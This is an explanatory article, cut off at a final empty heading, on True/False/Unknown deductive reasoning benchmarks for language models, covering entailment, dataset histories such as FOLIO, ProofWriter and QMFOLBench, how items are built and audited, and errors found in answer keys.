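# True/False/Unknown logic tests and what they show about how language models reason

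## What True, False and Unknown mean

A True/False/Unknown logic test is a set of questions for measuring how well a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, can reason deductively. Each question gives some statements, called premises, and another statement, called the conclusion. The correct answer is True if the premises prove the conclusion, False if they disprove it, and Unknown if they do neither. Researchers report the percentage of the model's answers that match an answer key. How well that percentage measures the model's reasoning depends first on what the three labels mean.

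Take four premises:

1. Every engineer has a badge.
2. Anyone with a badge or a guest pass may enter the lab.
3. Ana is an engineer.
4. Ben has no badge.

"Ana may enter the lab" is True because she is an engineer, every engineer has a badge, and anyone with a badge may enter. "Ben is an engineer" is False because an engineer would have a badge and Ben has none. "Ben may enter the lab" is Unknown because a guest pass also allows entry, and the premises don't establish whether Ben has one. A hasty reader would overlook the guest pass and answer False because Ben has no badge. The answer would still be Unknown if a fifth premise ruled out a guest pass, since the second premise gives two ways of getting in without excluding others. Ben might, for example, be a cleaner with standing permission.

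All three answers depend on entailment. Premises entail a conclusion if it is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. This includes far-fetched situations, so likelihood doesn't matter. A countermodel is a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and one is enough to show that the premises do not entail the conclusion. For "Ben may enter", a countermodel is a situation in which Ben is a stranger with no guest pass and no other kind of permission. A situation in which he has a guest pass is a countermodel to the opposite statement, "Ben may not enter". A statement is labeled Unknown only if both it and its opposite have countermodels.

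Logicians write S for the premises, H for the conclusion (the H is for "hypothesis"), ¬H for its negation, and S ⊨ H for "S entails H".

| Label | Definition | In the situations where S is true | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | S ⊨ H | H is always true | Ana may enter |
| False | S ⊨ ¬H | H is always false | Ben is an engineer |
| Unknown | S ⊭ H and S ⊭ ¬H | H is sometimes true, sometimes false | Ben may enter |

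*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions and also requires the premises to be consistent. If "Ben is an engineer" were added to the four premises above, no situation could make all five true. It would then be trivially true that Ana may enter the lab in every such situation, and also that she may not, so both True and False would fit. When the premises are consistent, exactly one label fits. Negating the conclusion then swaps True and False but leaves Unknown unchanged, so "Ben may enter" and "Ben may not enter" are both Unknown.

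A settled item is a question whose correct label is True or False, and an open item is one whose correct label is Unknown. Answering Unknown on a settled item is a false Unknown. Answering True or False on an open item is an unsupported verdict, which is the hasty reader's mistake about Ben.

### Why Unknown is not a third truth value

In any one situation, Ben either may enter the lab or may not. Unknown means that the premises don't settle which. Adding a premise about guest passes could change the label without changing whether Ben may enter. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) call Unknown "a third truth value" in *ProofWriter*, a collection of machine-generated reasoning problems. This loose wording does little harm there, because every question is a simple fact or a negated fact, but it misleads when a conclusion combines several statements.

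Some logics do have a third value. The American logician Stephen Kleene devised tables for working out the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts, where each part may be true, false or unknown. A few rows show how they work:

| P | Q | not P | P and Q | P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | unknown | false | unknown | true |
| false | unknown | true | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

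Let P be "Ben may enter". Its value is unknown, so "not P" is also unknown, and by the last row, "P or not P" is unknown too. But "Ben may enter or Ben may not enter" is true in every situation, so any premises entail it, and its correct label in a three-way test is True. "P and not P" is also unknown according to the tables, but its correct label is False.

The problem isn't limited to such trivial sentences. Suppose the premises include "Cara has a badge or a guest pass" and say that either one admits her to the lab. "Cara has a badge" and "Cara has a guest pass" are each Unknown, so the tables return unknown for the "or" statement, even though it is a premise. "Cara may enter the lab" is True, but to work that out a reasoner has to consider both cases and notice that they lead to the same conclusion.

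Sebastiani (2020), in *Are You Satisfied by This Partial Assignment?*, analyzes how tables of this kind relate to entailment when a description fixes some facts and leaves others blank. The known facts entail every statement the tables make true, but they can also entail statements the tables leave Unknown. Someone who used the tables to answer a three-way test would therefore never answer True or False without support, but would wrongly answer Unknown in many cases. The tables are fast to use because the number of steps grows modestly with the length of the statement, whereas checking entailment is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

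### Open and closed worlds

The Unknown label also depends on how a test treats statements that are neither given nor derivable from what is given. The open-world assumption counts them as unknown, while the closed-world assumption counts them as false. People make the closed-world assumption when they read a railway timetable and conclude that there is no train at 9.15 because none is listed.

If the badge premises are read like a timetable, anything that cannot be derived from them is false, and no answer is Unknown. No premise gives Ben a guest pass, so he has none. Nothing else admits him, so "Ben may enter" is False, as the hasty reader concluded. The fourth premise becomes unnecessary, because even without it there would be no way to derive that Ben has a badge. Conclusions also become less stable. If a fifth premise gives Ben a guest pass, "Ben may enter" changes from False to True.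 Under the entailment definitions, new premises that are consistent with the old ones can make an Unknown item True or False, but they cannot change an item that is already True or False.

Tafjord and colleagues made closed-world and open-world versions of their problems. A program lists everything that follows from the rules and then looks for the statement. If the statement is on the list, the answer is True, and if its negation is there, the answer is False. If neither appears, a positive statement is labeled False in the closed-world version and Unknown in the open-world version. RuleTaker, the earlier collection they built on, has only the labels True and False, and *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) describes its False as covering every conclusion that does not follow. A high score on RuleTaker therefore doesn't show that a model can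 tell a refuted statement from one the premises neither prove nor refute.

Even the open-world version of ProofWriter is slightly narrower than entailment. It treats a fact as established only if the fact is stated outright or is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions hold. No rule in the badge example has "is not an engineer" as its conclusion, so "Ben is an engineer" would be Unknown by that definition. Reaching False requires reasoning backwards from Ben's missing badge to the conclusion that he is not an engineer.

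### The history of the format

The three-way format is older than current language models. In *Using the Framework*, Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) published a test suite for FraCaS, a European research project on the computer analysis of meaning. Each problem has one or more premises and a question to answer with Yes, No or Don't know, using only the premises unless the problem indicates otherwise. MacCartney's machine-readable version, *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, has 346 problems. The answer is Yes for 52% of them, Don't know for 27% and No for 9%, and the rest have qualified answers such as "Not many". In many problems, the answer depends on a small change in wording. For example, if the premise is that an Irishman won the Nobel Prize for literature and the question is whether an Irishman has won a Nobel Prize, the answer is Yes. If the premise and question are swapped,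 the answer is Don't know, since the prize might have been for physics.

Cooper and colleagues gave two reasons for including inferences that fail. A suite of only valid inferences would be open to "conscious and unconscious cheating", since a system could answer Yes every time. They also thought that people's ability to see that something does not follow is probably as important to understanding language as seeing that something does. They knew this would be hard for a machine, because failing to find a proof does not show that none exists.

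From the mid-2000s, a series of competitions called Recognizing Textual Entailment used a looser standard. Systems had to judge whether one passage supports another. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) defines textual entailment by what a person with ordinary background knowledge would infer is most likely true. The annotators accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain. In one pair, the text reports that opponents of seal hunting believe it endangers the species, and the hypothesis is "Hunting endangers seal species". The annotators marked it YES. In a logic test, the label would be Unknown, because the text establishes only what the opponents believe.

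That competition's main task had only two labels, but an optional pilot had three. Voorhees (2008), in *Contradictions and Justifications*, explains that the pilot was added because a plain NO doesn't distinguish a hypothesis that contradicts the text from one that the text merely fails to support. The following year's competition adopted the three-way task, according to *TAC 2008 Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) Track* (2008), a page by NIST, the US standards institute that ran the competition.

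Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, made the format large enough for neural networks, with 570,152 sentence pairs labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. They showed paid workers the caption of a photograph and asked for three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photograph (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For a caption about two dogs running through a field, their neutral example has puppies running to catch a stick, and their contradiction has the pets sitting on a couch. The couch caption is false only because both captions describe the same photograph; as separate sentences, they could both be true. When other workers labelled a sample of the pairs again, they agreed least about neutral. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect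 agreement, neutral scored 0.60, entailment 0.72 and contradiction 0.77.

ProofWriter returned to strict deduction in 2020, using sentences that a program generated from templates. *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) also tests strict deduction, but in more natural English. It has 1,430 conclusions to judge against 487 sets of premises. It pairs each sentence with a formula of first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "every" and "some". The first badge premise becomes ∀x (Engineer(x) → Badge(x)), which means "for every x, if x is an engineer, then x has a badge". One FOLIO problem lists the six types of wild turkey and excludes five of them for a wild turkey named Tom, so the conclusion that Tom belongs to the sixth type is True. The conclusion that Joey is a wild turkey is Unknown because the premises do not mention Joey. Where a deduction needed common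 sense, such as the fact that a place within a city is also within that city's country, the annotators added it as a premise.

FOLIO's labels therefore look like those of the caption collection but follow a different standard. A model that applies everyday reading habits to a strict test will answer True when a conclusion is only probable, which counts as an error.

### What the third label adds, and what it leaves out

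Adding Unknown as a third label lowers the expected score from blind guessing to 33.3%, compared with 50% on a balanced two-label test. Schoelkopf and colleagues report 87 True, 78 False and 61 Unknown items in FOLIO's test set, so a model that always answered True would score 38.5%. The Unknown items also penalise a model that always picks True or False. Even if it judged every other item correctly, it would score only 165 of 226, or 73%.

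The badge example shows the same effect on a small scale. A model might follow a crude rule that gives False if a premise about the person contains "no" or "not", and True otherwise. It would correctly conclude that Ana may enter and that Ben is not an engineer, so it would get a perfect score on a test with only those two questions without connecting any two premises. But it would get the third question wrong, because the rule gives False for "Ben may enter".

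Such a rule is a shortcut that often yields the right label without deriving it from the premises. Adding Unknown as a third label removes some shortcuts but allows others. A model can answer Unknown about Ben because it didn't quickly find a proof, without considering a guest pass. Voorhees similarly found that systems in the 2007 pilot that answered UNKNOWN by default did very well on the items where it was correct. Huang and colleagues make the same point about language models, whose Unknown may mean that the premises don't settle the question or only that the model is uncertain.

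The central difficulty with three-way tests is that a valid derivation and a shortcut can end in the same label, and the score counts only the label. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, argue that scoring answers alone can inflate measured performance, since models sometimes reach right answers through plausible but spurious inferences. The problem predates language models. In a 2007 pilot, some teams submitted their systems' explanations, and Voorhees reports that systems reached correct decisions by faulty reasoning "uncomfortably often". One system was given a text in which the photographer Muybridge had developed an invention he called the Zoopraxiscope, and the hypothesis that he invented it. The system correctly answered YES, but its explanation was that whoever develops a thing manufactures it, and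 that "manufacture" and "invent" mean roughly the same.

Schoelkopf and colleagues designed FOLIO to keep "superficial strategies and shallow heuristics" from earning high scores. They had people read a sample of the answers that GPT-4, then among the most capable language models, got wrong. In about 5% of these, the model had reached the wrong label by using common sense as a shortcut. Because the sample included only wrong answers, it gives no estimate of how often a shortcut led GPT-4 to the right label.

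## How the questions are built

Whether a shortcut can reach the right label depends largely on choices that researchers make before any model sees the test. Building a three-way test takes seven steps, though the order varies:

1. Choose a logical fragment, which fixes the kinds of statement the premises may contain.
2. Generate rules ("every engineer has a badge") and facts ("Ana is an engineer").
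3. Derive the label.
4. Add distractors, which are extra premises that do not affect the answer.
5. Turn the formulas into English.
6. Verify that the English still has the intended label.
7. Balance the labels, so that no single answer does well by default.

Most teams start from formulas, because a program can compute a label from formulas far more reliably than from English. The hard part is then writing English that means exactly what the formulas mean. Teams use sentence templates, human authors or language models to do this.

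### Programs with sentence templates

For ProofWriter, Tafjord and colleagues chose Datalog, a simple rule language for databases. A fact gives something a property or relates two things, as in "Charlie is blue" or "The dog chases the lion". A rule has one or more conditions joined by "and", and a single conclusion. The language has no "or", but the open-world version allows "not" in both facts and rules. A program generates a small random set of facts and rules, then works out everything that follows from it.

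In one such set, Charlie is blue and big. Blue people are kind, kind people are young, and anyone big and young is quiet. "Charlie is quiet" is therefore True, and its proof has a depth of three because it uses three rules in sequence. At depth 0, the premises state the answer directly.

ProofWriter consists of five sets of about 100,000 questions each, with maximum proof depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Tafjord and colleagues describe the answers as equally divided among the labels, but they also report that the test portion of the deepest set has about 2,000 questions at each depth from 0 to 5, plus 8,000 that have no proof. In the open-world version, the answer to a question without a proof is Unknown. By those figures, a model that always answered Unknown would score 40% on this test, rather than the 33% it would score if the labels were equally divided.

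Templates keep the meaning of each sentence fixed, so nobody has to check the translation between logic and English, but they also make the text monotonous. Schoelkopf and colleagues counted only 101 distinct words and 48 sentence structures in ProofWriter. Another set of 40,000 questions uses paraphrases by paid workers, one of whom turned "Bob is cold" into "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold".

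ProofWriter's program generates statements first and then searches for proofs, which gives little control over the shape of the proofs. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator, Formal Logic Deduction (FLD), that builds the proof first. FLD picks a basic inference step at random, such as "from F, and F implies G, conclude G", and adds steps at either end until the proof is as large as required. The proof's starting statements become the premises. Its final statement becomes the conclusion of a True item, and the negation of that statement becomes the conclusion of a False item. To make an Unknown item, FLD deletes some of the premises that the proof needs.

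FLD also covers a wider fragment of logic. Its basic steps are the axioms of first-order logic, which together yield every valid inference in that logic, including proof by contradiction. RuleTaker, ProofWriter's predecessor, needs only two kinds of step, while FLD has about ten. Morishita and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the number of possible proof shapes grows as *k*^*d*, where *k* is the number of kinds of step and *d* is the depth. By that estimate, RuleTaker has 8 shapes at depth 3 and 256 at depth 8, while FLD has 1,000 and 100 million.

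FLD fills its sentence templates with random words. A typical premise is "the monomer is calyculate and is inflectional". Because the words are random, a model can't use common sense as a shortcut, but the test also shows little about whether the model can find the logic in ordinary prose. Each FLD collection has 30,000 training items and 1,000 test items, split equally among the three labels. Proof depth goes up to 3 in the main collection and up to 8 in a harder one.

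### Human authors

Students and researchers trained in logic spent 980 hours creating FOLIO, and they wrote its problems in two ways. For 304 sets of premises, an annotator opened random Wikipedia pages until one suggested a topic, then wrote premises, conclusions and formulas from scratch. For the other 183, a program first made templates by chaining together syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments such as "All M are P; all S are M; so all S are P". The annotators then replaced the letters with real categories and wrote natural sentences around them. FOLIO includes the templates because people find it slow and difficult to invent long, varied chains of logic. Most conclusions from the Wikipedia problems need one to five premises, and most from the templates need five to eight.

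Across the collection, the depth ranges from 0 to 7 and is most often 4. The vocabulary has 4,351 words. Reviewers rewrote 39.2% of the problems to remove factual errors or social bias, and other reviewers compared each sentence with its formula. A theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, then computed each label from the formulas, and the team compared the result with the annotator's label. This comparison exposes errors in an annotator's reasoning, but only a human reader can check whether a formula means the same thing as its sentence.

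The three labels are not equally common in FOLIO. In *LOGICPO*, a study of translation from English into logic, Vishwanadha, Ghosal and Aditya (2025) count 388 True, 286 False and 330 Unknown items in the training set. Unknown makes up 33% of that set but only 27% of the test set (61 of 226 items), where it is the rarest label. A model that learned the label frequencies from the training set would therefore guess Unknown too often on the test.

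### Provers combined with language models

A language model can write varied English far faster than a person, but it makes mistakes in long chains of reasoning. In *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore used a theorem prover, Prover9, for the logic and a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, for the wording. The resulting benchmark, ProverQA, covers "and", "or", "not", "if", "either … or … but not both", "every" and "some".

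The generator works backwards from the conclusion. It first fixes the conclusion's truth value, then picks a random rule that could lead to it, such as "if *f*₁ and *f*₂, then *f*₃". Prover9 computes the values that *f*₁ and *f*₂ must have. The generator then repeats the process for each of them until the proof has the planned number of steps. Qi and colleagues chose this direction because premises invented independently tend to be unconnected or contradictory.

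Before this stage, the language model writes a short background story from a name and a keyword. Once the proof is complete, the model replaces the letters with properties that suit the story. It writes two versions of each rule, one general and one about the main character, and keeps the general one if it agrees with common sense. "Everyone is either a musician or a poet, but not both" does not, so the model uses the version about the main character, a man called Sawyer.

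In the finished problem, Sawyer is a poet, so he is not a musician. He also performs, which by another premise means that he is either skilled at dancing or a musician, but not both. He is therefore skilled at dancing. He also has charisma, and skill at dancing and charisma together make him a successful dancer, so "Sawyer is a successful dancer" is True.

ProverQA has 1,500 items: 500 with proofs of one or two steps, 500 with three to five, and 500 with six to nine. The longest proofs also require backward inferences, such as concluding that *f*₁ is false because *f*₁ implies *f*₂ and *f*₂ is false.

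Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept this division of labor in *QMFOL* but wanted to vary one kind of difficulty at a time. They also doubted that the language model's English always preserved the logic. Their benchmark, QMFOLBench, is the most tightly controlled of the five collections compared here.

| Collection | Source of the English | Logical fragment | Size | Proof depth | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
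| ProofWriter | Templates | Datalog facts and rules | Five sets of about 100,000 questions | 0–5 | Described as equal shares of each label |
| FLD | Templates with random words | First-order logic | 30,000 training and 1,000 test items per collection | 1–3 or 1–8 | Equal shares of each label |
| FOLIO | People | First-order logic | 1,430 items | 0–7 | Test set: 38.5% True, 34.5% False, 27% Unknown |
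| ProverQA | Language model | First-order logic | 1,500 items | 1–9 | 500 items per difficulty level |
| QMFOLBench | Language model | First-order logic with one-place properties only | 2,880 items | 5–20 | 960 items per label |

The depth figures are only roughly comparable, since the teams count depth differently.

### QMFOL's algorithm

QMFOL works in monadic first-order logic, in which every statement is about one thing at a time. "Dana has a badge" is allowed, but "Dana manages Ben" is not. Every basic rule has the same form, with "and" on the left and "or" on the right:

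P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₘ → Q₁ ∨ … ∨ Qₙ

A single rule has a depth of one. Its width is the number of "and"s and "or"s in it, which is *m* + *n* − 2.

To build a set of rules with depth *D* and width *W*, the algorithm first makes a plain chain of *D* rules, each with one condition and one conclusion. With *D* = 2, the chain might be "everyone who works nights has a badge" and "everyone with a badge may enter the lab". It then widens the rules *W* times. Each time, it picks a rule at random and adds a new property, either to the left with "and" or to the right with "or". With *W* = 2, the result might be:

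- Nights → Badge ∨ Guest pass
- Badge ∧ Training → Lab

In English, the rules are that everyone who works nights has a badge or a guest pass, and that everyone with a badge and safety training may enter the lab.

The next step merges all the rules into one, which Zheng and colleagues call the implicit rule. Its left side joins with "and" every property that no rule has as a conclusion. Its right side joins with "or" every property that no rule has as a condition. Here, that gives:

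Nights ∧ Training → Lab ∨ Guest pass

"Badge" drops out because it is the conclusion of one rule and a condition of the other. The merged rule follows because someone who works nights and has had the training may enter the lab if she has a badge and has a guest pass if she doesn't, so the right side holds in both cases. The implicit rule contains *W* + 2 properties however long the chain is, one for each end of the chain and one for each widening. A solver needs every rule in the set to prove it.

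The algorithm then chooses facts that settle part of the implicit rule. These facts, written *f*, assert some of the properties on the left and deny some of those on the right. Call the properties that remain on the left L₁, L₂ and so on, and those that remain on the right R₁, R₂ and so on. Four formulas produce the labels:

| Label | Facts supplied | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| True | *f* | (L₁ ∧ L₂ ∧ …) → (R₁ ∨ R₂ ∨ …) |
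| False | *f* | L₁ ∧ L₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬R₁ ∧ ¬R₂ ∧ … |
| Unknown, by an unresolved "or" | *f* and L₁ ∧ L₂ ∧ … | Some of the R's, but not all, joined by "or" |
| Unknown, by reversal | *f* and some of the R's, but not all, joined by "or" | L₁ ∧ L₂ ∧ … |

Suppose Dana has had the training and has no guest pass. The implicit rule then simplifies to "if Dana works nights, she may enter the lab", which is the conclusion of the True item. The False item's conclusion is the negation, "Dana works nights and may not enter the lab".

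In the Unknown items, the facts include Dana's training but not whether she has a guest pass. The rule then reduces to "if Dana works nights, she may enter the lab or has a guest pass". One item adds that she works nights and asks whether she may enter the lab. The other adds that she may enter the lab and asks whether she works nights.

The unresolved "or" is easiest to see in the smallest case, with *D* = 1 and *W* = 1. The premises are A, and "A implies B or C". They leave three possible situations:

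| A | B | C | Are the premises true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes |
| true | true | false | yes |
| true | false | true | yes |
| true | false | false | no |

B is true in two of the three situations that fit the premises and false in the other, so "B" is Unknown. The situation where only C is true is a countermodel to "B", and each of the other two is a countermodel to "not B". "B or C" is True, and "neither B nor C" is False. If a further premise ruled out C, "B" would become True.

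QMFOLBench varies depth and width (5, 10, 15 or 20 each), the number of distractors (five counts from 0 to 20) and the topic (food, animals, university or mathematics). With the three labels, that makes 960 combinations, each with three items. Even with chains this long, the best model Zheng and colleagues tested answered 99% of the items correctly.

Even when the labels are equally common, a model trained on QMFOL items could learn to guess the label from the form of the conclusion without reading the premises. A True item has an "if … then" conclusion. A False item's conclusion combines some properties with the absence of others, and it takes the form "there is an animal that …" unless it is about a named individual. An Unknown item usually has a plainer conclusion. The example Zheng and colleagues print for each label fits this pattern. This shortcut is inferred from QMFOL's formulas,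 and it matters less for models that have never seen the benchmark.

### Ways to make an open item

QMFOL's two kinds of Unknown are among four common ways of leaving a question open:

| Method | Premises | Conclusion left open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a needed fact | Every engineer has a badge. Anyone with a badge may enter the lab. | Ana may enter the lab. |
| Leave an "or" unresolved | Ana has a badge or a parking permit. Anyone with a badge may enter the lab. | Ana may enter the lab. |
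| Reverse a conditional | Every engineer has a badge. Ana has a badge. | Ana is an engineer. |
| Ask about something unrelated | Every engineer has a badge. Ana is an engineer. | Joey speaks French. |

FLD makes Unknown items by deleting facts needed for the proof. This requires some care, because if another premise supplies the missing step, the answer is still True or False. Qi and colleagues made the Unknown items in their training data by replacing the conclusion with a random fact, which is often unrelated to the premises. FOLIO's annotators used several methods, including asking something unrelated, such as whether Joey is a wild turkey.

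An unrelated question is too easy because a model can answer it by matching words. If "Joey" appears nowhere in the premises, "Unknown" is a safe guess, and the model doesn't have to apply or even understand any rule. If most of the questions whose answer is "Unknown" are like this, a model can score well on them without being able to recognize a failed proof.

A near miss is a question whose answer is Unknown but whose premises come close to settling it. The names and properties all match, and some of the rules apply, but the proof is missing a step. To answer correctly for the right reason, a model has to follow the argument to that point and notice the gap. A careless reader will assume the missing step and answer incorrectly.

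One FOLIO problem states that moths are not butterflies, that butterflies have thin antennae, and that *Cerura vinula* is a moth. The correct answer for "*Cerura vinula* does not have thin antennae" is Unknown, because the premises don't say whether moths have thin antennae too, but GPT-4 answered True. The premises mention both *Cerura vinula* and antennae, so checking for those terms would give a model no reason to answer Unknown.

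Tafjord and colleagues built a program that can measure how close an unproved statement is to being proved, although they used it for another purpose. It tries every possible additional fact and uses a theorem prover to check which ones would complete a proof. In one problem, young people are smart and smart people are rough, but the only fact about Dave is that he is round. Adding the fact that he is young, or that he is smart, would make "Dave is rough" True. For about 30% of the unproved statements in their test data, no single fact would be enough. ProofWriter's Unknown items therefore vary widely in how close they are to a proof, and overall accuracy on Unknown averages over these differences.

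### Distractors

If the proof uses every premise, a model can do well by combining whatever it is given. When a problem includes distractors, which the proof doesn't use, the model has to choose which premises to combine. A weak distractor differs so much from the other premises that a model can easily discard it. For example, the ProverQA problem about Sawyer includes the premise that Alice is a poet, which a model can ignore because the question isn't about Alice.

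Harder distractors resemble the premises that matter. The Sawyer problem also has a rule that anyone who either practices waltz or masters tango, but not both, has good dance skills. The premises establish nothing about Sawyer and either dance, so a model that tries to use this rule has to abandon it and find another route.

FLD produces such premises in three ways. It can copy a needed premise and change its logic, so that "if not A and B, then C" appears alongside "if A and B, then C". It can copy a needed premise and replace one word. Or it can build a complete second proof that leads to a different conclusion and add the premises of that proof. A model that starts from those premises can reason correctly for several steps and reach a conclusion that doesn't help answer the question.

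QMFOL adds a distractor either by copying a basic rule and replacing one of its properties with a new one, or by writing an extra rule that links an existing property to between one and four new properties. The copying method does not change the answer, because the new property appears nowhere else. Suppose the distractor is "everyone with a library card and safety training may enter the lab", where having a library card is the new property. In any situation that fits the original premises, we can assume that nobody has a library card, which makes the new rule true and changes nothing else. Every countermodel to the original conclusion therefore survives, and an item whose answer was Unknown stays Unknown.

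Distractors can lower a model's accuracy. GPT-4o answered 50.0% of the hardest ProverQA items correctly. Its score rose to 57.4% when Qi and colleagues removed the distractors, and to 62.4% when they also put the premises in the order of the proof. Longer text alone does not explain such effects. On QMFOLBench, 20 distractors cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 77% to 50%, but a similar amount of irrelevant filler lowered it by only one point.

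### The round-trip check

A language model can change the logic of a question when it writes the English. Qi and colleagues print an example from ProverQA's hardest items, about a dog called Buster. The premises are that Buster is obedient, that "Buster is either obedient or playful, but not necessarily both", and that he is playful or loving, or both. The official proof concludes from Buster's obedience that he is not playful, and therefore that he must be loving, so the answer key lists True.

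That proof needs an exclusive "either … or", but "not necessarily both" allows both. A dog that is obedient and playful but not loving is a countermodel, so the correct label for the English sentences is Unknown. Prover9 could not have caught this mistake because it works only on the formulas.

Zheng and colleagues added a step to catch such mistakes. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2, in its reasoning mode, turns the formulas into English and then translates the English back into formulas. The theorem prover Vampire computes the label from these new formulas. If this label matches the intended one, the item enters the benchmark. If not, the model writes new English, and after a set number of failures the program discards the item.

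This procedure compares only labels, so a faulty translation can pass if it happens to produce the right label. Vishwanadha and colleagues manually checked a sample of 48 translations from English into logic by one of their models. All 48 had the correct label, True, but six had misread "either … or".

The check probably catches fewer faults in open items than in settled ones, though this is an inference from the procedure, not a measured result. Suppose a translation uses "has a badge" in one rule and "carries identification" in the next. The prover treats these as unrelated properties and cannot connect the two rules. If the proof of a settled item needs that connection, the prover returns Unknown and the program rejects the translation. In an open item, Unknown is the intended label, so the faulty translation passes.

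The check rejects an open item only if the fault creates a proof or a contradiction. A fault can create a contradiction, as in a sample problem that Qi and colleagues include in their prompts. The premises imply that a woman called Paola is not skilled in mathematics, but one sentence says she is "actually both" skilled in mathematics and artistically inclined. Still, mistakes probably break a logical connection more often than they complete one.

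Data from Vishwanadha and colleagues also suggest this. They had language models translate each FOLIO training problem into formulas 30 times, and selected training examples from the translations for which Prover9 returned the correct label. Unknown items made up 33% of the original problems but 52% of the selected translations. They call accuracy on this label "highly unreliable" because inconsistent names or a single wrong formula can also produce Unknown. The comparison with QMFOL is imperfect because Vishwanadha and colleagues used much smaller models and selected only some of the matching translations, and Unknown problems might also have been easier to translate.

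A translation fault that slips through doesn't necessarily make the answer key wrong. If the English for an Unknown item loses a connection between two rules, Unknown is still correct, but a carefully built near miss may have become an easy question about unrelated things. The key is wrong only if the English accidentally settles the question and the translation back into logic hides this. For a True or False item, the English would have to break the proof and the translation back would have to repair it. A model that read "not necessarily both" as "not both" would repair the proof about Buster in this way. Using the same model to translate in both directions may make such matching mistakes more likely.

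Zheng and colleagues also inspected 50 random items by hand and found no inconsistencies. This is reassuring, but a sample of 50 with no faults is still compatible with a fault rate of up to about 6%. Only about 17 of the 50 would have been open items, so the fault rate among those could be as high as about 16%.

QMFOL's design allows a stricter check. Every open item uses the same rules as a True item that could be built, and proving that True item requires all of those rules. The program could keep the English rules, swap in the True item's facts and conclusion, and run the round trip again. If the prover returned True, the translation would have preserved the connections between the rules, and the prover's Unknown for the original question would be much better evidence that the item is open for the intended reason.

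## Errors and hidden assumptions in the answer keys

FOLIO's annotators wrote its English by hand, and people often assume things without noticing. In one FOLIO problem, all students who want a long vacation have summer as their favorite season, and James wants a long vacation. The published label for "James's favorite season is summer" is True. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked part of FOLIO and changed this label to Unknown, because no premise states that James is a student.

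### Why Unknown is the most exposed label

Anyone who assumes James is a student has added an unstated premise. Adding a consistent premise can change an answer from Unknown to True or False, but it never changes an answer that is already True or False. A translation that loses information can break a proof and change a True or False answer to Unknown.

In both cases, one of the two labels is Unknown. Confusing True with False requires a different error, such as a missing "not". The corrections in *FOLIO validation curated*, which Brunello and colleagues released, fit this pattern. They changed 8 labels among the first 73 conclusions, 7 from True or False to Unknown and 1 from Unknown to True.

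A mistranslated premise can also contradict another premise, which makes any conclusion provable. *Prove What You Can* (2026) reports on a repair step in which a prover revised 378 labels for items from FOLIO, ProofWriter and ProverQA. Of these revisions, 52 were wrong, 41 of them on items whose premise formulas contradicted each other. The prover tried to prove the conclusion before its negation, so it answered True all 41 times, although the correct label was False for 28 items and Unknown for 13. For another 28 items with contradictory premises, the answer was correct only because the label happened to be True.

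One problem was that some translations of "either … or" allowed both options to be true. This only loses information in a plain statement, but in the condition of a rule it makes the rule apply to more cases, which can create a contradiction.

### The audit of FOLIO

Brunello and colleagues audited FOLIO's validation split, the data developers use to check models during development. Two reviewers who had studied logic, a doctoral student and a research fellow, each reviewed half of the entries and then checked the other's half. They disagreed on 9.1% of entries about whether the formula was correct, and on 10.2% about whether the English was ambiguous. They resolved these disagreements by discussion.

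| Finding | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entries with a wrong formula | 117 of 275 | 42.5% |
| Entries with an ambiguous sentence | 49 of 275 | 17.8% |
| Wrong labels | 17 of 202 | 8.4% |

The paper describes the 17 wrong labels as 8.4% of the dataset, but this is the percentage of the 202 conclusions, the only entries with labels. The dataset also contains 73 sets of premises, and 17 is 6.2% of all 275 entries.

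The mix of entries also affects the 42.5%, because a set of premises has about six sentences and one wrong formula makes the whole set count as wrong. If each faulty entry contains just one sentence with a wrong formula, then about 18% of the roughly 640 sentences have wrong formulas.

Wrong formulas do the most harm in tests of translation from English into logic, where a model can lose marks for a correct translation. Brunello and colleagues had three models translate the entries and scored the translations against both the original and the corrected formulas. With the corrected formulas, the score of Google's Gemma 4 31B rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, and the other two models gained 11 and 13 points. Some of the gain may come from the list of symbols given to the models, which was also corrected.

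These gains don't mean that three-way scores on FOLIO are too low by a similar amount, because in an ordinary three-way test the model sees only the English and is scored only against the labels. The 17 wrong labels affect those scores, but the 117 wrong formulas affect them only if they led to wrong labels.

Errors and hidden assumptions could easily enter the answer keys if a program derived the labels. Brunello and colleagues ran the original formulas through Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Z3's label differed from the published one 18% of the time. They attribute this mostly to wrong formulas, and a small part (2%) to unstated background knowledge.

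Most of these mismatches also involve Unknown. Z3 could process the original formulas for 58 of the first 73 conclusions, and its label differed from the published one for 11 of those. In 9 of the 11, the published label was True or False and Z3 returned Unknown. In one case, the premises imply the conclusion that the wrestler Roderick Strong leads a professional wrestling stable. But the premise formulas spell his name "roderickStrong" and the conclusion formula spells it "roderickstrong", so Z3 treated the two spellings as different people.

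### Background knowledge and ambiguity

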